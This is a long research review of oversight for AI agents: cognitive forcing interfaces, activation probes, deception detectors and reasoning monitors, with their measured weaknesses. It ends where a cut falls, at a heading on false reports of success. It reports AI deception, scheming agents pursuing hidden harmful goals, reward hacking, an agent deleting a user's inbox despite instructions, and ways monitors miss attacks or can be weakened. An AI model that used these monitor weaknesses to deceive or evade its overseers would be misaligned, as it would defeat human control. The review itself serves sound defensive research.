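Cognitive forcing designs are interfaces that require some thought before a person can accept an AI system's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI system made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. People using the forcing designs had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

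When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove. With forcing, that rate fell to 48%, and the share of correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI help got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

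People also liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones and rated them as more complex. Those who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction could choose a less safe one. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than other people did in the full task of removing the right ingredient and picking the best substitute, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

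Later results are mixed. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on plans, which are closer to what an agent's user reviews. They showed 214 people an AI system's plan and draft for several writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. Before judging the work, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. None of the three kinds of questioning made people significantly less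 likely to accept faulty work than no questioning did.

The assumptions group accepted the smallest amount of faulty work and the what-if group the largest, yet people rated the what-if questions as more helpful. The advantage of the assumptions questions is also doubtful, because an analysis that adjusted for people's traits and repeated answers linked those questions to less accurate feedback than having no questions.

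The most worrying result for oversight comes from a study of an AI assistant that got worse while people were using it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told everyone the assistant had been 96% accurate in validation. Its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

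Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had committed to an answer first scored 52% and the others 65%, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The first answers had not become significantly less accurate, so participants were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

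The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture, and real failures are rarely so complete. But the study gives a reason to be careful about telling the people who check a monitor's work how accurate it is. Someone who has heard that a system is 96% accurate may assume that a disagreement with it is their own mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, which may explain why forcing works in some experiments and not in others. The effort of checking may matter too. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For a command that deletes branches, a list of the branches it would delete might therefore help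 more than a compulsory pause.

### Experienced users who recognize machine-written text

Some people learn to recognize an AI system's output. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether nonfiction articles came from a person or a language model. Four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing flagged 93% and wrongly flagged 3%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. The first group still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the second.

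The experts judged 300 articles in total, half of them machine-written, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. The researchers gave them no training or feedback. They had probably learned from daily use already, because people who ask a model for text know that the model wrote it. Reviewers of an agent's conduct can rarely be that certain of the right answer.

The experts could say what they had noticed. About 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as the overuse of "crucial" and "testament." Others mentioned predictable sentence patterns, flawless grammar, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. Inexperienced readers often treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. Because the experts had time to highlight passages and write a paragraph about each article, the experiment is better evidence that they had learned to recognize patterns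 than that they could do so quickly.

A new model could make a trusted cue misleading. One expert caught at least 87% of the articles from earlier models but only 17% of those from OpenAI's o1-Pro, because that model used contractions and slang, which the expert took as signs of a human writer. Another, who relied heavily on words ChatGPT often uses, wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in the set that included text from Claude. The majority vote stayed accurate because the experts looked for different things and so made different mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the person seldom caught what the check missed.

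Russell and colleagues then turned the experts' cues into a written guide and told o1-Pro to use it to write articles that would avoid detection. The expert who had trusted slang caught none of the 30 articles, but the experts' majority vote still caught all of them. GPT-4o caught one when it judged the same articles with the guide. The experts were evidently using signs they had not managed to write down, so a checklist drawn from interviews may include only some of the signs a skilled reviewer uses.

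The experts' success may not carry over to permission prompts. Half of the articles were machine-written, so the experts were not looking for something rare, and recognizing a model's style is different from recognizing that an agent has exceeded its instructions.

### From approving each action to interrupting the agent

Experienced users also supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in.

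Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and intervening rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not show that these users catch more harm, since people have more reason to interrupt an agent that never pauses for approval. The experienced users in the records are also those who kept using the product, and they may have differed from other newcomers from the start.

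People interrupt agents mostly because of the quality of the work. In Anthropic's sample, as classified by Claude, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting can work well when a mistaken approach develops over several minutes, because the user knows what the result should look like.

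Interrupting an agent works badly when its action takes effect at once. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Permission prompts are most valuable for such actions, which may be rare enough for people to review properly. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. But Claude made that estimate from limited context, and a system that relied on the same kind of judgment to decide when to ask would never show a person a destructive command it had wrongly classed as reversible.

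## Tests of probes and trained classifiers

A probe can score every token an AI agent reads or writes, which no person could keep up with. But probes and trained text classifiers, like human experts, depend on the cases they learned from, so the most informative tests use different kinds of cases.

### How a linear probe works

The builder of a probe collects examples and labels each one harmful (1) or harmless (0). The monitored model then processes the examples while the builder records the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network. For each token these form a list of numbers, h, usually thousands of entries long. A linear probe has a list of weights, w, with one weight for each entry, and a single offset, b. It computes

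p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. The monitored model does not change.

Suppose the activations had only two entries, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −3. A four-token message might then score as follows.

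| Token | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | −3 | 0.05 |

The builder has to combine these into one score for the message. Averaging the four totals gives −0.75, or a score of 0.32. Taking the maximum gives a score of 0.95. A moving window averages neighboring tokens and keeps the highest average. With a window of two tokens, that average is 1, or a score of 0.73. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If it gave the third token 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the total would be 1.5 and the score 0.82.

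The choice matters more as messages get longer. If 96 harmless tokens with totals of −2 followed these four, the average would drop to −1.95 and the score to 0.12, while the maximum would stay at 0.95. But using the maximum causes more false alarms on long messages. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless message of 100 tokens would then set off an alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time.

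Finally, the builder sets the threshold by running the probe on harmless traffic. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 100 of 10,000 harmless messages exceed. The rate will stay near 1% only if later traffic resembles that sample.

A text classifier reads the text itself rather than the monitored model's activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built some by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a score, then training the whole model on labeled examples. Such a classifier has to process all the text again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe adds almost nothing to that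 cost because it uses activations the model has already computed. In that paper's tests on requests for help with biological weapons, the better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize conversations in which a wrong answer could do real harm, such as requests for medical advice. These probes can help an overseer decide where to look more closely, although high stakes are a feature of the situation, not misbehavior. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the training examples and tested probes for Llama 3.3 70B on six other datasets, including medical notes, harmful requests and conversations about mental health. The best probes had an average area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 0.91. Language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed similarly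 but used about a million times as much computation.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is sufficient as the only check where a false alarm directly affects users, but that a probe is useful as a first filter. In an online summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding only 32 labeled examples from the target setting raised the probe's average AUC to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97.

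Handwritten test messages exposed some of the probe's errors. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery out through "emergency exit doors", but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It missed messages advocating "responsible money laundering", and its score could fall when a harmful request followed a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. The researchers had tried to remove training examples that depended too much on telltale words, so this kind of filtering does not fully prevent these errors.

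GPT-4o also labeled the test conversations, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases. Human labelers agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, so its standard for high stakes was at least reasonable.

### Deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect a model's intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and follow both instructions with the same statement. The probe learns to tell from the model's activations which instruction came first. Training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. In the original tests, the probe's AUC was above 0.96 on examples in which a model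 concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

The original paper also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. Correcting the mistake lowered recall to 73%.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. The results depended heavily on the kind of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one dataset as a game in which the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The AUC was 0.984 for that game, but only 0.374 when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means honest answers tended to get higher deception scores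 than lies.

In one example, the model had instructions to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by downplaying information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

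Natarajan and colleagues then trained 16 probes, each for a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Using the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because they chose the best probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, on artificial examples where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers within each dataset, although some of that information may have reflected quirks of the dataset.

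The training data contained only lies that models had been instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes could also detect lies that a model had learned to tell. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the chains of thought to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored about 0.5 and a new probe by Cooney and colleagues scored 0.65, whereas detectors of these kinds had scored above 0.8 on instructed lies by the same base models.

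Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For instance, a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, in which case it is not lying. Wrong labels would spoil both the training and testing of a probe.

More varied training data seems to help probes a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Most of these end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. To monitor an agent, they add a similar question after each action and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In simulated office and software tasks where some agents were secretly pursuing a second goal, the best probe detected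 the harmful steps with an AUC of 0.987. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

These results suggest that narrow training data caused many of the earlier failures. But the sabotaging agents had instructions to pursue the second goal, so the tests do not cover agents that pursue one on their own. For one set of long tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because broader questions produced too many false alarms. An overseer would not know to ask such a specific question about misbehavior that nobody had expected. An AUC of 0.987 is also compatible with many misses. If scores followed bell curves, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% would be about 79%.

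### Inputs much longer than the training examples

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini provide the clearest evidence on distribution shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts for most of the training because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with software code.

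| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Maximum | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Moving window with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The four-token example explains most of this table. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage until the probe misses it, while taking the maximum lets any one of a million tokens in a harmless prompt set off a false alarm. A moving window of ten tokens avoids both problems fairly well, since even a brief request fills the window but a single odd token does not. Tests on short prompts did not reveal these problems. On those prompts, the probe that missed 88% of long attacks did about as well as the one that missed 3% of them.

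Kramár and colleagues selected the moving-window probe for further tests, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The moving-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. It also flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Deliberate evasion makes detection harder, and the probe missed 42% of the attacks in one set of disguised requests.

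The best way to combine tokens depends on the purpose. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, taking the maximum or using a moving window did worse than averaging or attention, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it, whereas a request for an attack can fit into one sentence.

### Cyber misuse by agents

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe scores every token and keeps a running memory of the session. They divided sessions into short passages, and a language model labeled each one by working through a fixed series of policy questions. Because each passage had its own label, the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then let Beam's refusal pass. The probe's quick judgments are therefore learned from about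 a million deliberate ones, far more feedback than a human reviewer could ever get.

The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation sample. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model reading the text. In one session, a user described wiping a company's billing records as routine "offboarding" work. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while the language model flagged neither.

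The test sessions came from the same sources as the training sessions, and the researchers left out passages whose labels were uncertain. Results on other material were mixed. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but that rate would still produce 5,600 false alarms in a million sessions. It caught 79% of single harmful requests made outside an agent session and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions. Text monitors did better on these single requests when the false-positive rate had to be low.

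The probe had two other weaknesses that matter for overseeing an agent's own conduct: it caught harmful requests from users more often than harmful help from the model, and it became less accurate later in long sessions. Alfano and colleagues studied misuse by people and did not test a model that was trying to avoid the monitor. The probe's high recall is therefore little evidence that it would catch an agent that misbehaves without a harmful request from its user.

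### What an added instruction contributes

Some builders add a short instruction after the user's message, apply the probe at the end of the instruction, and then discard the instruction so that the model's reply does not change. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such an instruction helps. They trained probes for three models and tested the probes on nine datasets of malicious prompts, each time excluding the tested dataset from training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were as follows:

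| Added instruction | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 31% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.893 | 22% |
| Classify the message as A or B | 0.934 | 22% |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |

An instruction to read carefully did not help this model, just as an instruction to be careful did not help the medical residents. Asking for a classification raised the AUC by almost four points, even when the labels were meaningless. Naming the real categories did not raise the AUC further, but it greatly increased recall at a low false-positive rate. David and Fomin warn that recall at that single point is noisy. The benefit also varied between models. For Gemma 4, even the instruction to read carefully raised recall, while for Qwen 3.5 no instruction had much effect.

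The two classification instructions had almost the same AUC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one gave more than twice the recall of the other. Performance also varied greatly between kinds of attack. With the best instruction, the Llama probe caught 94% of plainly harmful requests in one dataset, but only 30% to 32% of prompt injections, which are texts designed to make a model disregard its instructions, in three other datasets.

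Even with such an instruction, the model writes nothing before the probe produces its score, so the probe is still not a reasoning monitor. It is unclear why meaningless labels help. On Gemma, the instruction made the activations for malicious prompts from different datasets more similar, but David and Fomin do not know why asking for a classification has this effect.

### Features that merely accompany the label

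The failure on long prompts came mainly from the way a probe combines tokens. Many of the other failures happened because the probe learned a feature that happened to accompany the label in its training examples. Suppose the first entry of h measures alarming words and the second measures real danger. In the training data, every dangerous message has both, so h = (1, 1), and every harmless message has neither, so h = (0, 0). A probe with w = (4, 0) and b = −2 uses only the words, and one with w = (0, 4) and b = −2 uses only the danger.

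| Message | h | Probe using words | Probe using danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous training example | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmless training example | (0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Food delivery through an emergency exit | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Calmly worded dangerous request | (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Neither the training examples nor new examples from the same source can be used to distinguish the two probes. David and Fomin cite a real case from Cheng Wang and colleagues (2025), whose probes for malicious prompts scored above 98% on familiar data but failed on other datasets. The probes had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction.

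An overseer has little chance of noticing the mistake from a score alone. The word-based probe gives 0.88 to both the food delivery and a real emergency, and the score doesn't show which feature produced it. If a reasoning monitor wrote that it had flagged the delivery because of the word "emergency", a reader could object at once, although a monitor's written reasons are not always its real ones.

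Inspecting the probe's weights does not help much either. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) points out that a single activation rarely corresponds to a recognizable concept, so a list of thousands of weights can't be read as a list of reasons. The paper presents readable probes that use short logical rules, such as "flag if feature 1 or feature 2 is present." The features come from a separate network that breaks activations down into parts, many of which have short English descriptions. Across 24 classification tasks, rules with at most five logical operations averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes.

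Readable rules can expose a shortcut. One of Spanioli and David's rules, for a task about whether a passage answers a question, used features described as crisis terminology, intellectual property and punctuation, which have no obvious bearing on the task. The rule most likely picked up peculiarities of the dataset. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and Spanioli and David acknowledge that some are vague or wrong. They also have not tested whether people can use these rules to find errors more reliably.

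The most reliable way to find a shortcut is to test cases where the suspected feature would predict the wrong label, such as harmless messages that contain alarming words. This requires someone to suspect the feature first, but a second monitor of a different kind can help find shortcuts that nobody suspects. The workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* found that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, so cases where the two disagree are worth checking.

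## Tests of monitors that reason before judging

A reasoning monitor's written analysis gives a reader more to check than a probe's score. But the analysis takes longer to produce, and it can be persuasive even when it is wrong. How well these monitors work depends on what they read and what kind of misbehavior they have to find.

### From a transcript to a decision

A monitor for an AI agent usually reads the user's request and a record of the agent's actions and their results. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can spot unethical plans, prompts the monitor to write its thoughts as it reads, summarize its conclusion, and end with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty. For the agent that tried to delete remote branches, the monitor might note that the user never mentioned the server and give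 a score of 80.

As with a probe, the builder sets a threshold by running the monitor on harmless transcripts. In *Back to Basics* (2026), any later transcript that scores above the threshold goes to a person.

A written score can be too coarse to achieve the intended false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor scores only in multiples of ten, and 3% of harmless transcripts score above 60 but only 0.2% score above 70. No threshold would then produce a false-positive rate of 1%. The *PreAct-Bench* prompt includes an instruction to give precise scores instead of multiples of 5 or 10, presumably for this reason.

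### Arguing both sides before the verdict

A monitor that writes a single line of argument may adopt an interpretation in its first sentence and use the rest to defend it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a classifier meant to avoid this. ARBITER judges whether a user's prompt is safe, not whether an agent behaves well, but a monitor for agents could follow the same steps.

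ARBITER first writes the strongest plausible harmless interpretation of the prompt, then the strongest plausible harmful one. It compares the two, names the one with better support, and gives a label along with any words that made the prompt unsafe. Like structured reflection in medicine, the procedure makes it look for evidence against the first impression. If someone asks how to kill a computer process, for example, only the word "kill" supports the harmful interpretation.

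To create the training examples, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write these analyses from the prompt alone, without the correct label. They limited each interpretation to 24 tokens and the comparison to 40. They then trained the same model to write the analysis followed by the correct verdict. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so a long analysis can drown out the verdict. The researchers instead averaged the error separately over each part of the output and minimized a weighted sum:

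L = 1.0 L(label) + 1.0 L(cited words) + 0.5 L(winner) + 0.2 L(alignment) + 0.1 L(analysis) + 0.1 L(formatting)

The alignment term is lower when the model's activations for the comparison resemble those for the correct interpretation. If an output has 120 tokens and the label is one of them, the label would carry less than 1% of the weight in ordinary training, but in this formula it carries 1.0 out of 2.9, or about a third.

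Islam and colleagues trained versions of the model on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and reach 100 for a perfect classifier. The averages are as follows:

| What the model writes | Training | Same dataset (3 tests) | Other datasets (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Ordinary | 84.4 | 75.3 |
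| One line of reasoning | Ordinary | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Both sides | Ordinary | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| One line of reasoning | Weighted | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Both sides (ARBITER) | Weighted | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With ordinary training, both kinds of reasoning made the model worse on average. With weighted training, ARBITER beat the version without reasoning by 1.5 points on unfamiliar datasets, but the researchers did not try weighted training without reasoning, so the gain could come from the weighting alone. The evidence for arguing both sides is better, because ARBITER beat the one-line version with the same training on all six unfamiliar tests, by 0.1 to 4.2 points. Model size also matters for unfamiliar material. A version with 3 billion parameters, trained on one dataset, scored 60 on another where the 8-billion version scored 80.

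On a test that mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones containing alarming words, ARBITER flagged 97% of the harmful prompts and 4.8% of the harmless ones. Alarming words had misled the probe for high-stakes conversations. The researchers did not run their model without reasoning on this test, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helped.

Two people read ARBITER's output for 200 prompts and found that the written comparison disagreed with the verdict that followed it in about 15% of cases and reached the correct answer in about 80%. On the full test set these prompts came from, ARBITER wrongly flagged 13.5% of safe prompts and missed 14% of unsafe ones, so its verdicts would be right about 86% of the time on an evenly split sample. The verdicts seem somewhat more accurate than the reasoning, which suggests that the model takes part of its answer straight from the prompt. The words it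 cites as evidence may better show what its verdict depends on, because deleting them from the prompt made it less confident that the prompt was unsafe.

ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a version without reasoning took. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), by the same researchers, replaces the written analysis with 32 special tokens after the prompt, some for each interpretation and some for the comparison. The model processes them all in one pass. Training pushes the activations at these tokens toward the activations ARBITER had while writing the corresponding text.

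The new model was 19 times as fast as ARBITER and scored within 1.5 points of it on all nine tests, higher on six and lower on three. A model that has learned from written analyses therefore seems to gain little from writing them out before it decides, at least when judging prompts. The new model can still write an analysis on request, but it does so after the verdict, so the analysis doesn't affect the decision. The analysis is better read as a plausible justification than as a record of how the model decided.

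### Learning from a larger model's analyses

ARBITER learned from analyses by a model of its own size. Builders more often use a larger model as a teacher and then have to deal with its mistakes. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed the runs of AI agents. For each run, it wrote about the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the current action, whether that action fitted the task, and whether it was secure. It then chose one of three decisions. "Proceed" lets the agent continue, "refuse" stops a harmful task, and "update" tells the agent to drop the harmful part of its plan and carry on with the rest.

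The researchers knew the right decision for each task from how they had set it up and which tools the agent had called. They discarded any GPT-5.4 analysis that reached a different decision and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the rest, giving more weight to those GPT-5.4 had written with more confidence. This filter removes analyses with wrong verdicts, but it keeps those that support a right verdict with a bad argument. It probably also discards many of the hardest cases, since GPT-5.4 is more likely to get those wrong.

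*ConsisGuard* (2026) instead gives its teacher the correct label and has it justify that label from a written safety policy. A filter then removes justifications with a weak basis in the policy. This method can provide analyses even for cases the teacher would have misjudged, but Islam and colleagues object that a model trained on such examples learns to defend a decision rather than weigh the alternatives.

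Sun and colleagues compared their monitor, which gives agents written feedback, with an existing monitor that turns a safety rating into a yes or no. They tested both on agents that met malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Averaged over four agents, the attacks succeeded 8% of the time with the new monitor and 4% with the existing one. But the agents completed the user's original task 73% of the time with the new monitor and only 24% with the existing one. So the written feedback was mainly useful for telling the agent how to continue safely.

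### Monitors that read only the agent's actions

Some researchers withhold the agent's chain of thought from the monitor. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the chain of thought may not reflect the agent's real reasons, may become unreadable, and may not exist in future models. They built monitors to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Each monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, writes its reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

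Real examples of scheming are scarce, so the researchers had language models write 2,000 transcripts, half of them harmless, from a definition of scheming. They used these to choose the monitors' instructions, then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. In half of these, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside its main task, such as creating a hidden administrator account while setting up cloud storage. The researchers removed the secret instructions from the transcripts and ran a program to confirm that the agent had succeeded.

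Prompts chosen on the artificial transcripts also worked on the more realistic ones. Picking the best of several simple prompts did as well as having a program refine the prompt at length, and further refinement only fitted the monitor to quirks of the artificial transcripts. Developers should therefore work on more realistic test cases before polishing the prompt.

As in most tests of deception probes, the agents were following instructions. An agent with a harmful goal of its own might wait for a better opportunity or leave different signs. Storf and colleagues also excluded about 49% of the runs with secret instructions because the agent had not completed the harmful task. An overseer would want to know about failed attempts too, but this test doesn't measure how many a monitor would catch.

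Researchers who wait for agents to misbehave without instructions get very few cases. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In 300 runs without a prompt to cheat, a small agent tried it only four times. That is too few to measure recall, but the other runs are useful for testing false alarms.

A monitor with 8 billion parameters flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes in one configuration, and 30% and 26% in another. Mistaking failure for cheating can't explain most of these flags, because the monitor flagged successes nearly as often. A monitor with 3 billion parameters flagged only about 2% of each, but it flagged almost nothing at all, so this may reflect a high threshold rather than better judgment.

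### Reading the agent's chain of thought

An agent's reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions leave unclear. If the agent that tried to delete the remote branches had written "the user probably meant only the local ones, but this is tidier," its reasoning would show a monitor that it had noticed the difference. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a monitor that reads the chain of thought and must give evidence for each judgment, so a person can check the verdict.

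Researchers use the term monitorability for how easily a monitor can detect misbehavior from what a model writes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) measures it with a quantity called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or nothing, at most 0.25 if it flags cases at random, and 1 if it is perfect. The measure is convenient for comparing models under the same monitor but a poor guide to whether a monitor is usable when misbehavior is rare.

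The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has a g-mean² of 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. A monitor with 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has the same g-mean². But at the example's base rate, the first monitor raises about 111 false alarms for each correct one, and the second raises about 1,010.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a measure that does not require models to misbehave. A language model rates whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult questions. The researchers present this as a measure of how monitorable models are by default, and say that it cannot replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

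OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that this lack of control is reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning at will should have trouble hiding a plan from a monitor that reads it. That protection would be lost if models gained this control. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026), developers can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behavior by training it to reason more briefly or by penalizing reasoning that a monitor flags.

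Anwar and Bakker found they could restore the link by training models to increase the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. In three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. In models with normal reasoning, it made both chain-of-thought monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe behavior. Developers could therefore train models to be more monitorable, in addition to avoiding training that makes them less so.

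An agent's reasoning, even when it is honest, helps a monitor only if it contains a sign of the problem. An agent that plans to sabotage a program may write the plan down, but one that wrongly believes it has finished a task has no plan to reveal, and its reasoning may repeat the mistake.

### False reports of success

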